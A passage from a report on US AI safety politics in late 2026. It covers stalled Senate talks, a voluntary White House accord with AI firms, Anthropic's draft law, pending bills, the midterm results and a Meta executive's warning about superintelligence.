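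Cruz described its subject as catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". His position had changed a great deal since 2025, but like Amodei in 2023, he focused on the part of the danger involving human attackers and familiar weapons. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reports that the negotiators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

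The talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that he was frustrated, that the two parties had not agreed on the bill, and that no committee would act on it before the election. The House had only four working days left when members came back on 14 September, and Johnson used them for a narrow bill on data centres. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked congressional leaders to hold a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*) but did not get one before the recess.

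On the day the Senate talks publicly stalled, Trump signed an accord with Altman, Amodei, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. It deals mostly with voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump had encouraged the industry to police itself. The accord did not need approval from Congress, and companies can leave it without breaking any law.

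In October Anthropic circulated its own draft law. It would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, but only if a judge agreed. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the summer. That bill would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model by emergency order.

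| Measure | What it does or would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's law on AI auditors | Sets rules for independent auditors of AI products | Law since 9 September |
| White House accord | Internal and external safety audits | Signed in September, voluntary |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Makes companies able to shut systems down, and lets the government order it | Not passed |
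| FRONTIER Act | Audits, incident reports and emergency orders | Not passed, and under revision |
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune's bill | Duty to take reasonable precautions | No agreement |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bans superintelligence and pauses advanced AI | Not passed |

Legislation again came from California, which had passed the milder safety law of 2025. Its governor signed the bill on auditors the day after Coxon resigned, too soon for Coxon to have inspired it.

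### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring.

The next warning came from Meta, whose senior staff had not signed the 2023 statement on extinction. On 22 November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what people did over the next year would have great consequences. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as saying it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement".

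Wang was reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's claim that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that is more than 160 years old. Wang reasoned that AI should soon be able to do AI research, because it is much less demanding than that proof. The comparison is shaky. Raj (2026) reports in *Superintelligence is arriving* that other mathematicians were still checking the proof. Mathematicians can also check a proof line by line, while a researcher has to choose which experiments are worth running and may wait months to learn whether the choice was right.

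Wang asked the industry to take "meaningfully different actions" from its present course. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang did not say that Meta would stop or that governments should step in, Common Dreams reports. Wang came closest to a proposal the next day, when he noted that Mark Zuckerberg had called on all AI companies to use most of their computing power for customers instead of recursive self-improvement. Kokotajlo had recommended much the same to the Senate, but he wanted the government to intervene.

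By then, lawmakers had begun to use the scientists' vocabulary in their bills. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was revising the FRONTIER Act to require disclosures and audits when a company uses AI to build its next models. More than two dozen House members joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation, with Moran as one of its three chairs. In the Senate, John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee on AI. Cruz opposed the idea but told WFTV, in *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, that he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. Some Democrats about to become committee chairs lobbied against a select committee because they wanted to keep AI under their own committees.

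On 4 December AP found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. Even if Democrats agree, they will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Trump can still veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.
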